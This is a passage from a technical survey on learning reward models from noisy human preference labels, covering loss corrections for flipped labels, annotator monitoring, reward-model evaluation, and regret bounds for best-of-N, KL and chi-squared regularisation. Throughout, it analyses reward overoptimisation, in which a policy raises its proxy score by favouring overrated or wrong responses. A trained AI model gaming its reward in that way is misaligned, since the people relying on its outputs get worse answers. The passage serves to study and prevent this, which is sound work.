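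Pair-dependent noise can seriously mislead a reward model even when the average error rate is low. Suppose a certain kind of factual error should decide the label on 5% of pairs, but judges miss it and choose the wrong response 70% of the time. If every other label is correct, only 3.5% of labels are wrong, but the reward model learns the wrong ranking on every pair of that kind. A policy can then raise its score by making that kind of error more often.

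Noise can also vary between annotators. *RE-PO* criticises standard methods for treating all labels as equally reliable, although annotators differ in expertise and effort. HelpSteer3 provides some direct evidence of differences between annotators. Those from one company mostly called a response "better", while those from another, who worked on the multilingual pairs, gave more verdicts near a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality.

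### Correcting the loss for random flips

If the flip rate is known, a developer can remove its average effect from the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed replacing the usual loss on each comparison with

((1 − ε) · loss(label) − ε · loss(flipped label)) / (1 − 2ε).

They developed it for DPO, but it works equally well for a separate reward model. To see why, let a be the loss on the true label and b the loss on its opposite. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the average corrected loss is

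[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)a − εb) + ε((1 − ε)b − εa)] / (1 − 2ε).

The terms in b cancel. The terms in a add up to ((1 − ε)² − ε²)a, which equals (1 − 2ε)a, so the whole expression equals a.

At ε = 0.2, the recorded label has a weight of 1.33 and its opposite a weight of −0.33. If the model scores the truly preferred response 1 higher than the other, the uncorrected loss is a = 0.313 for a correct label and b = 1.313 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are then −0.020 and 1.647. With 80% of labels correct and 20% flipped, the corrected loss averages 0.313, which equals the loss on clean labels.

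The correction is right on average but makes each label noisier. For a lead of d, flips give the corrected loss a variance of

ε(1 − ε)d² / (1 − 2ε)².

The denominator shrinks to zero as ε approaches one half, where labels are coin tosses and there is nothing to recover. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound implies that the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as training on clean labels. For a lead of 1:

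| ε | Weight on label | Weight on flipped label | Standard deviation of loss | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 5.0 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 25 | 2,500 times |

The correction also makes overfitting to small counts worse. If a share q of the recorded labels favours A, the best-fitting probability that A wins is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the example of ten judges and two answers about ice, seven votes for the correct answer gave a lead of 0.85 under the ordinary loss. With ε = 0.2, the same seven votes give a lead of 1.61, and eight give an infinite lead. For a pair with a single comparison, the push on the winner's score stays at ε/(1 − 2ε) or more as its lead grows, instead of fading as it does under the ordinary loss, so arm 3's lucky win in the three-armed example would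 cause harm sooner. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee avoids this by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded.

Label smoothing uses a plus sign where the noise correction uses a minus sign, and it has the opposite effect. It further shrinks the reward gaps between responses that random label flips have already shrunk. This limits overfitting to single comparisons but adds more bias.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared smoothing with the correction on a task where GPT-2 continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 40% of labels flipped, the average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean labels. With a separate reward model and PPO, the figures were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, in the same order. The conditions suited the correction because the flip rate was known and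 uniform and every pair had a clear winner.

On real data nobody knows the flip rate ε, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. Overestimating it is dangerous. For example, if a developer set ε to the detector's figure of 38.97% for HH-RLHF, the preferred response would get an infinite reward lead in any pair on which more than 61% of judges agreed.

### Recording how strong a preference is

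Many datasets ask annotators whether a response is slightly better, better or much better. The three-day test suggests that this helps because strong preferences are more reliable: consistency was 59% for slight preferences and 74% for strong ones. If repeated judgements are independent, people pick their usual favourite about 71% of the time when the preference is slight and about 85% when it is strong. By the sample-size formula above, one strong label is then worth nearly three slight ones. That ratio is rough because the sample is small, but it supports giving strong labels more weight.

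Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the loss on each comparison by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. The resulting reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers, against 91.5% with the ordinary loss. Using these strengths to set a margin, the minimum lead that the winner should have, gave no improvement (91.5%).

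*Beyond Binary Preferences* uses the data to learn thresholds on the scale of reward differences, so that a difference between two neighbouring thresholds most naturally corresponds to a verdict such as "slightly better". On RewardBench this cut a Llama reward model's errors from 433 to 282. The average size of the errors also fell by 87%, but that figure is less informative because the method penalises large thresholds and so tends to shrink every score. Across three base models and two datasets, the learned thresholds usually matched or beat fixed weights and margins, but for Mistral trained on HelpSteer2 they scored 77.9% and fixed weights scored 80.0%.

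Learned thresholds work well even when annotators don't use the scale as its designer intended. When the researchers shifted every label by one grade, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on the original labels. But a single set of thresholds can't correct for differences between groups of annotators, so the two companies' annotators in HelpSteer3 would need separate sets.

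### Monitoring annotators

A company can reduce corruption at its source by checking annotators' work, but preference labels are hard to check because a careful judge may honestly disagree with the checker. Liu and colleagues showed how much this matters. If an annotator is careful on a share c of pairs, and careful annotators and experts prefer A with probabilities p and p_e, the annotator agrees with the expert with probability

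1/2 + 2c(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2).

When both the annotator and the expert see response A as better by 1, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 60.7% of the time, and one who tosses a coin on a fifth of pairs agrees 58.5% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart with 5% false-positive and false-negative rates would take about 5,700 such checks. Real datasets include clearer pairs, which make careless annotators easier to detect, but Liu and colleagues calculated that even the best possible test would need between 100 and 500 checks per annotator on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A company with enough expert time to do that every week could have the experts label the data instead.

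Liu and colleagues recommend showing annotators some pairs twice instead. If fully careful annotators always repeated their choices, the occasional coin-tosser would repeat 90% of theirs, and about 30 repeated pairs would be enough to tell the two apart. Their model allows for some inconsistency in careful people, which they expect to be small. The three-day test, in which participants repeated only 68% of their choices, casts doubt on that. If those participants were fully careful, the coin-tosser would repeat 64%, and the company would need about 1,900 repeated pairs. This is still better than expert checks on pairs with a lead of 1, but it is no longer cheap. Repeating pairs within a few hours might give higher consistency, partly because people remember their answers.

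A company can also use monitoring to set annotators' pay. In Liu and colleagues' model, if pay rises steadily with measured agreement, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, the loss shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√(n log n).

### When the labels are consistently biased

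An annotator who always prefers the longer answer passes every repeat check. The flip correction doesn't help either, because it assumes errors are equally likely in both directions. The hurried judges overrated the wrong answer about ice and chose it 62% of the time, a lead of 0.5 in log-odds. If random flips had shrunk that lead, the correction would restore it, still in favour of the wrong answer. If there were no random flips but a developer assumed a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the correction would increase the lead to 0.87.

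Changing how responses are presented can remove some labelling biases. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, but a preference for whichever response annotators read last would produce the same pattern. Showing each pair in random order turns such a preference into random noise, which more data can average out. Random order doesn't remove biases towards a confident tone or extra length, because these are features of the response itself.

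High agreement between annotators does not mean that their labels are unbiased. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples and language-model annotators on more than 90%, but annotators who share a bias also agree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports an example in automatic evaluators, which favoured answers that drew on a user's personal history much more often than the users did. Finding such a bias requires a standard from outside the labels, such as a factual check or the users' own judgements, though these judgements can also be biased.

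## Measuring a reward model's error, and what the measures predict

A developer who has fitted a reward model to noisy labels needs to know how wrong the model is and whether optimising against it will produce good responses. The common measures of error are all averages over some collection of responses, but optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, which may contribute little to the average.

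Suppose the reference policy gives answer A half the time, answer B almost half the time and answer C once in 10,000 times. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −2. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 2. The test set consists of random pairs of the reference policy's answers, labelled by judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model. The mistake about C has the following effects:

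| Measure | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Held-out cross-entropy | rises by 0.0003 nats |
| Held-out accuracy | falls by 0.017 percentage points |
| Expected calibration error | rises to about 0.00015 |
| Mean squared error under the reference policy | rises to 0.0016 |
| Weighted parameter error | rises to 0.057 |
| Regret of the highest-scoring answer | rises to 3 |

A test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about two that include C, but best-of-10,000 sampling would return C 63% of the time. C can also become common under a KL penalty. At η = 8.5, C's one-point lead in score offsets its being 5,000 times rarer than A, so the optimised policy gives the two answers equal probability.

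### Held-out loss, accuracy and calibration

*Held-out cross-entropy* is averaged over fresh comparisons, so its value depends on the prompts, responses and judges used. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Its lowest possible value is above zero because judges disagree. If the true reward of one response is 1 higher than the other's in every pair, even the true reward has a loss of 0.58. A developer who doesn't know this minimum can compare two reward models on the same test set but can't tell how far either is from the true reward.

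*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. It has a similar ceiling, 73% if every lead is 1. It also ignores the size of leads, so putting a bad response ahead by 0.01 counts the same as putting it ahead by 10.

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often judges choose each response. When it gives responses a 73% chance of winning, judges choose them 73% of the time. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, which groups pairs by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. It is perfectly calibrated if the order within each pair is random, but it is useless for choosing responses. Grouping can also hide mistakes. In the example, the model wrongly gives C a 73% chance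 of beating A, but this prediction is grouped with thousands of correct ones about A and B.

### From squared error to regret

*Mean squared error under the reference policy* averages (r̂ − r\*)² over that policy's responses. Comparisons don't fix the level of the reward, so the scores for each prompt must first be shifted to the level of the true rewards. Calculating this measure requires knowing the true reward. Unlike accuracy, it leads directly to a bound on regret.

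Let ε² be the mean squared error for a prompt, y\* the best response and ŷ the highest-scoring one. Since r̂(ŷ) is at least r̂(y\*), the regret of choosing ŷ is at most the error on y\* plus the error on ŷ. A response with probability p under the reference policy contributes p times its squared error to the average. It follows that

regret ≤ ε · √(1/π_ref(y\*) + 1/π_ref(ŷ)).

In the example, ε is 0.04, the bound is 4.0, and the actual regret is 3. If no response has a probability below 1 in 10,000, a mean squared error below 0.0000005 guarantees a regret below 0.1. A long free-form answer can have a far smaller probability, and no realistic error would then be small enough to guarantee this.

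Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved results of this kind for reinforcement learning in general. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, so a developer can in principle reduce the error until the policy is safe. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, and regularising the policy does not remove the problem.

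Best-of-N allows a more practical bound. It multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, so if the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, the mean squared error on the chosen responses is at most Nε². With ε = 0.04, the root-mean-square error on the chosen responses is at most 0.32 for N = 64 and at most 4 for N = 10,000. A measurement made on the reference policy's responses is therefore informative when optimisation is light, but becomes gradually less so as N grows.

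### Parameter error in the directions the data cover

Statistical theorists often measure the error in a reward model's parameters instead of its scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features. For a language model, the features could be the outputs of its last hidden layer. The true parameters are θ\* and the MLE is θ̂.

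The error they bound is weighted by the matrix

Σ = (1/M) · Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ,

where z_i is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. The weighted error is √((θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ\*)), which has a simple meaning: it is the root-mean-square error in the predicted lead over the pairs in the dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ, and provided the comparisons cover every direction that matters,

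weighted error ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / M),

where C is a constant. If R is the largest lead that the model allows, γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), which is the slope of the logistic function at R. (The lemma as printed uses the largest single reward in place of R, but two rewards of opposite sign can differ by twice that, and the paper's theorem on rankings uses the larger figure.) When some directions have no data, a version with an extra term still holds, but in those directions it only restates the assumption that the parameters are bounded.

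The proof compares the slope of the training loss with its curvature. At the true parameters the slope is not exactly zero, because the judges' picks are random. Over d directions, this randomness typically adds up to a slope of at most √(d/4M). The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so its minimum can't be further from the true parameters than twice the slope divided by γ. This gives a typical error of at most √(d/M)/γ, which has the following values:

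| Features (d) | Comparisons (M) | Largest lead (R) | Limit on typical error in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4 | 1.79 |
| 4,096 | 300,000 | 2 | 1.11 |

The limit doubles with four times as many features and halves with four times as many comparisons. The reward range has a much larger effect. Raising the largest lead from 2 to 4 multiplies the limit by six, and restoring the original precision would take 35 times as many comparisons. When one response leads by a lot, nearly every judge picks it, so the labels barely help distinguish a lead of 4 from a lead of 5. The bound assumes every pair is this uninformative, so it is looser than necessary for a dataset of mostly close pairs. In the last row, which has as many features as a typical model with 8 billion parameters, the limit is more than half of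 the largest possible lead.

The weighted error mainly misses errors in directions that the comparisons rarely test. In the three-armed example, only one comparison in 1,001 involved arm 3. The conversion factor for that pair is therefore √1,001, or about 32, so a weighted error of 0.1 is compatible with an error of 3.2 in arm 3's lead. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gap can persist with any amount of data. They construct a linear problem with four responses in which choosing the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 of reward on average for every M above 1. Guarantees for policies therefore need a further condition on coverage.

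### Deep reward models and ambiguous labels

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop the assumption of a linear reward. They measure squared error summed over *all* responses to a prompt, however rare, and prove that

regret ≤ c · (squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α)),

where α, between 0 and 1, describes how clear the judges' preferences are. A larger α means fewer prompts on which the best response is nearly tied with another. With a squared error of 0.01 and c = 1, the bound is 0.22 with no assumption about clarity, 0.10 at α = 0.5, and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1. Clear preferences help because a small error in the scores can't change which response ranks first if the best one is far ahead. The bound is loose for small α. By the same reasoning as in the bound for a single prompt, regret is at most √2 times the square root of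 the squared error, or 0.14 here, without any assumption about clarity.

To guarantee a small squared error, Luo and colleagues assume that comparisons connect every response strongly enough to the others, which excludes cases like arm 3. Even with this assumption, their error bound shrinks very slowly with more data. For a reward with ten inputs and a bounded slope, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons when preferences are as clear as possible, and about 69 billion times as many with no assumption about clarity.

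Their experiment used two possible responses per prompt and 16,384 training comparisons. For between 10% and 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6, then drew the label using that value. Regret on clean test data rose and became more variable as the share of these ambiguous labels grew. The experiment is better evidence about corrupted labels than about close calls, because the true rewards stayed the same and a pair with a clear winner could receive a nearly random label. In a real close call, choosing the worse response adds little regret.

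They also varied the network from 4 to 4,096 units per layer and from 3 to 13 layers. Regret first fell as networks grew, then rose once the extra capacity mainly fitted noise. A wide range of intermediate sizes did almost equally well.

### How well accuracy predicts the optimised policy

Published benchmarks mostly report accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested what accuracy predicts. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings. For each pairing, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising a policy against the proxy by the gain from optimising it against the gold model directly.

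Accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models shared an architecture and differed mainly in random label noise. Expected calibration error had almost no predictive value, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

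Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy were the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. They solved the resulting integral numerically, but it has a closed form. If a is accuracy against the true ranking, each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected

sin²(π(a − 1/2))

points of true reward. This is 0.21 at an accuracy of 65%, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. Under this assumption, accuracy determines how well optimisation works, and true reward never falls. In their best-of-N tests, however, some proxies with similar accuracy led to almost no decline in the gold score and others to a clear one. Accuracy can't distinguish independent noise from errors that favour bad responses.

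Accuracy predicted the outcome slightly better when it was measured with more responses per prompt. Using five responses instead of two raised its rank correlation with the outcome from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With the number of human comparisons held constant, extra responses still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

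### Designing a more predictive benchmark

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 benchmark designs using 14 public reward models. They chose mathematics because correct answers provide a true reward that doesn't depend on a human or artificial judge. For each reward model, they drew 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N law to both the proxy reward and the true reward. Their "degree of overoptimisation" is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. They then calculated how much of the variation in this quantity each benchmark explained (r²):

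| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a human | One, by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, by random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, by random models | Three, by random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

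RewardBench used the design in the first row for mathematics. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for versions rewritten by a model, and the incorrect GPT-4 solutions were also long. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring short solutions. The third row follows RM-Bench, which changes the style of responses. Rewording one solution added much less variety than collecting solutions from different models.

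Kim and colleagues recommend making the correct and incorrect responses as alike as possible apart from correctness, comparing several of each, and drawing them from many models. In the fourth row and the last, a reward model passes a problem only if it scores every correct solution above every incorrect one. One overrated incorrect solution is enough to fail the problem, just as one is enough to make best-of-N select a wrong answer. But a test with nine incorrect solutions will usually miss a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

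The degree of overoptimisation captures more than falls in true reward. For example, it equals 1 if true reward rises steadily at half the rate of proxy reward. It predicts the results of policies trained with PPO, with an r² above 0.7. Its strong relationship with best-of-64 results is less surprising, because both come from best-of-N sampling on the same 500 problems.

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only for its correlation with this measure, and compare the problem to Goodhart's law. One benchmark design explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimisation but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. But each PPO test included only nine or ten reward models, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for varied responses is stronger, because the improvement is much larger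 and appears with both policies. In best-of-16 tests with nine reward models, Kim and colleagues' design also ranked the models better on code and safety than RewardBench and RM-Bench did, although its r² on safety was not significant.

### The spread of scores depends on the policy

PPO learns from differences between the scores of the policy's own responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* calls the variance of these scores the *reward variance*. It proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the lower limit on training time grows tenfold.

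The covariance rule for sycophancy in the first section also applies to true reward, and it explains why the proxy's accuracy and the spread of its scores both matter. Weak optimisation raises the average true reward by about η times the covariance between the true and proxy rewards. That covariance is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Accuracy reflects the correlation but not the spread.

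Experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy used rewards on the same overall scale, so differences in variance came from how well the scores separated the policy's own responses. After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is not a general finding, because the comparison covered only a handful of rewards, including one with perfect accuracy and artificially compressed scores. Over longer training, inaccurate proxies stopped improving the true reward sooner and sometimes reduced it.

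Accuracy on a standard dataset can be especially misleading for a particular policy. A reward model trained only on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset was 76% accurate on that dataset but 59% accurate on the Pythia policy's responses. One trained only on the policy's responses was 63% accurate on UltraFeedback and 66% accurate on the policy's responses, and had twice the reward variance. The policy trained better with reward models whose training data included its own responses.

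The best of four public reward models also depended on the initial policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but its inaccuracy kept it from producing the largest gains in true reward. Best-of-N, by contrast, uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the differences between its scores.

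Newer benchmarks show the same difference between selection and training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) covers 113 reward models and strongly predicts their best-of-N performance. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. A single leaderboard position can't capture this factor, which depends on the policy a developer intends to train.

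Benchmark scores may also fail to predict outcomes because they count correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. *R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which explain their verdicts in writing. On HelpSteer3, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, while a score that also checked the explanations correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to separate the models well. For personal preferences, even an improved benchmark can predict outcomes only weakly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) outperforms two earlier tests, but its rankings of reward models have rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

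## Regret bounds for a fixed dataset: pessimism and coverage

Under stated assumptions, regret bounds can give an upper limit on how much true reward a policy will lose. A benchmark can rank reward models but can't provide this limit. The simplest setting is a fixed dataset, where the developer has M comparisons and can't ask the judges for more.

The previous section limited the regret of choosing the highest-scoring response, ŷ, by the errors on ŷ and on the best response, y\*. Keeping the signs of those errors gives

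regret ≤ [r\*(y\*) − r̂(y\*)] + [r̂(ŷ) − r\*(ŷ)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the reward model underestimates the reward of one particular response. The second is the amount by which it overestimates the reward of the response it scores highest, and selecting the highest score favours responses with large overestimates. Keeping the second bracket small requires good data on every response that might score highest.

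Pessimism removes that requirement. Suppose the developer can attach a margin u(y) to each score so that, with high probability, every true reward lies within its margin. A pessimistic policy ranks responses by r̂(y) − u(y). When the margins hold, these lowered scores never exceed the true rewards, so the second bracket can't be positive and the regret is at most 2u(y\*), which depends only on the margin for the best response. If one response has an estimate of 1.0 with a margin of 0.1, and another has 1.2 with a margin of 0.8, their lowered scores are 0.9 and 0.4, so the pessimistic policy chooses the first. It may miss a better response this way, but only one that the data cover poorly.

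### A pessimistic version of the MLE

Zhu and colleagues worked this idea out for preference data in their 2023 paper, for a linear reward θ · φ(x, y). Their bound on the weighted parameter error gives a radius f, which shrinks like √(d/M) for d features. The pessimistic MLE keeps every θ within that radius of the fitted θ̂, scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these θ gives it, and picks the policy with the best such score. For a single response the score is

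θ̂ · (φ(y) − v) − f · √((φ(y) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(y) − v)),

where Σ is the matrix of feature differences from the previous section. (If the data leave some directions empty, a small constant added to the diagonal of Σ makes it invertible.) The vector v holds the features of some common response. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a response's lead over a familiar one can be well known even when its absolute level is not.

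The regret is at most 2f times the square-root term for the best response. This guarantee requires bounded rewards, which Zhu and colleagues ensure by limiting the lengths of φ and θ. It also requires the dataset to cover the best response, meaning that that response's square-root term stays bounded as M grows.

Their four-response example shows the difference from the plain MLE. Judges compare a1 with a2 in M − 1 comparisons and a2 with a3 once. They never see a4, which is the best response. The single comparison goes to a2, the worse response, with probability 0.27. The table gives typical scores for large M when that happens:

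| Response | Features | True reward | MLE score | Pessimistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | about f√M |
| a2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | about f√M |
| a3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | about f |

As in the three-armed example, one lucky win does the damage. It pushes the first parameter up until it meets the limit on θ, and the plain policy then gives a1 or a2 and loses at least 1. Its average regret is therefore about 0.27 or more for any large M. (Zhu and colleagues' more cautious count gives 0.13, which they report as at least 0.1.)

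As long as the margins hold, the pessimistic scores of a1 and a2 can't exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1.0, so the pessimistic policy picks a3 or a4 and loses at most 0.1. It consistently picks a4 once the margin for a4 falls below 0.1. With margins of two standard errors, that takes roughly 1,600 comparisons.

The dataset covers a4, although nobody judged it, because a4 differs from a3 in the same feature by which a1 differs from a2. This is why the theory describes coverage in terms of directions in feature space rather than individual responses. Transferring the comparison in this way is only as accurate as the linear model.

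Zhu and colleagues proved that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on pessimism's worst-case regret by more than a constant factor. But the guarantee applies to the reward that generated the labels. If hurried judges overrate a confident wrong answer in a thousand comparisons, pessimism subtracts only a small margin for uncertainty, so nearly all of the overestimate remains.

Nobody can compute these margins exactly for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty used for InstructGPT has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near familiar responses. Later work found that this effect is too weak.

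### The coverage coefficient and a floor on regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a finished reward model and ask how well any method could use it. They measure the model by its mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's responses, and they measure a policy π by its *coverage coefficient*,

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

A large coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy. For a policy that always gives the same response, it is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference policy, so it is 25 if that probability is 4%.

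The coefficient controls how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. The average error under π equals the average of (π/π_ref) · |r̂ − r\*| under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|r̂ − r\*| ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

A matching floor exists. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value that the reference policy allows, Huang and colleagues construct a true reward and a reward model with error at most ε² for which the method's regret is at least

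¼ · √(C · ε²)

relative to some policy with a coefficient of at most C. No method can therefore guarantee less on every instance.

When C = 25 and the root-mean-square error is ε = 0.01, with rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound on regret is ¼ · √(25 · 0.0001) = 0.0125. A small example shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 4%, and the reward model scores both 0.50, but one is worth 0.55. All other answers are worse and have correct scores. The mean squared error is then 0.04 · 0.05² = 0.0001, which equals ε². Either of the two answers could be the better one, and the scores are the same in both cases. In at least one of these cases, any method therefore picks the wrong answer at least half the time and loses at least 0.025 on average.

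The floor halves if the squared error ε² falls by a factor of four, or if good responses become four times as common under the reference policy. Better training before the preference stage can therefore improve the guarantee as much as a better reward model can. The floor also applies to errors from any source, including biased judges, provided that ε² is measured against the reward the developer actually wants.

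### Why best-of-N gets worse beyond some N

For best-of-N, the 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues gives a regret of at most order

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward and N is at least of order C · log(R/ε). The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the one to be matched. The second term is the previous section's limit on the error of the chosen responses, which rises with N.

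Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound for C = 25, ε = 0.01 and R = 1 is 0.26 at N = 300, 0.34 at N = 1,000 and 1.0 at N = 10,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The best choice of N gives a regret of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), again ignoring the logarithm, while the floor is of order (C · ε²)^(1/2). Here C · ε² is 0.0025, so these are 0.14 and 0.05.

Huang and colleagues constructed problems with good coverage where the regret does grow like √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors, so the growth is not an artifact of a loose bound. They also showed that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N has regret of at least order ε^(2/3), so knowing C and ε would not let a developer choose an N that always reaches the floor. Increasing N makes it easier to find good responses but also increases exposure to errors.

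Best-of-N does come close to the floor under a stricter condition, which replaces the average ratio in C with the largest ratio, C_∞. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses with probabilities of one half and one in a million, and another policy gives them 99.9% and 0.1% of the time. The average ratio is then 3, but the largest is 1,000. If the aim is to give correct answers, and the policy to match is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, every ratio is the same. C and C_∞ are then equal, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

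### Why a χ² penalty restrains rare responses more than KL

An earlier paper by an overlapping group asked whether overoptimisation happens because a fixed dataset holds too little information or because existing methods use it badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, concluded that much of the fault lies with the KL penalty. They replaced it with the χ² divergence,

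χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = ½ · (C(π) − 1).

This penalty charges directly for the coverage coefficient, the quantity that determines how much the reward model's error can grow.

The two penalties differ most for rare responses. Let w be the factor by which a policy multiplies a response's probability. The marginal penalty for raising w grows like log w under KL and like w under χ². At w = 5,000, it is about 8.5 under KL and about 5,000 under χ². As a result, if rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy can multiply a probability by up to e^(ηR) under KL but by at most 1 + ηR under χ².

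The previous section's three answers make a good test. There, the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives the rare answer C a score of 2 instead of −2. The table shows how often each optimal policy gives C, the overrated answer, and the policy's average true reward:

| η | Overrated answer, KL | True reward, KL | Overrated answer, χ² | True reward, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.88 | 0.04% | 1.00 |
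| 5 | 2.9% | 0.91 | 0.07% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 81% | −1.4 | 0.12% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100% | −2.0 | 1.0% | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −2.0 | 10% | 0.70 |

The same η gives a different strength under each penalty, so the columns are best compared as whole curves. With KL, the true reward peaks at about 0.95 and collapses soon afterwards. With χ², it stays above 0.96 from η = 2 to η = 100. The χ² penalty therefore leaves a developer far more room for error in choosing η, although overoptimisation still occurs, and from η = 10,000 the policy gives the overrated answer every time.

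The general guarantee takes a few lines. Let π̂ maximise E[r̂] − (1/η) · χ², and let C be the coefficient of any policy one hopes to match. Overestimation can raise π̂'s apparent reward by at most √(C(π̂) · ε²), while the penalty charges it C(π̂)/2η, apart from a constant that cancels in the comparison. For any value of C(π̂),

√(C(π̂) · ε²) − C(π̂)/2η ≤ ηε²/2.

However far the policy strays, its net gain from errors stays below this limit. Adding the reward model's possible error on the policy to be matched, and that policy's own penalty, gives

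regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + C/2η + ηε²/2.

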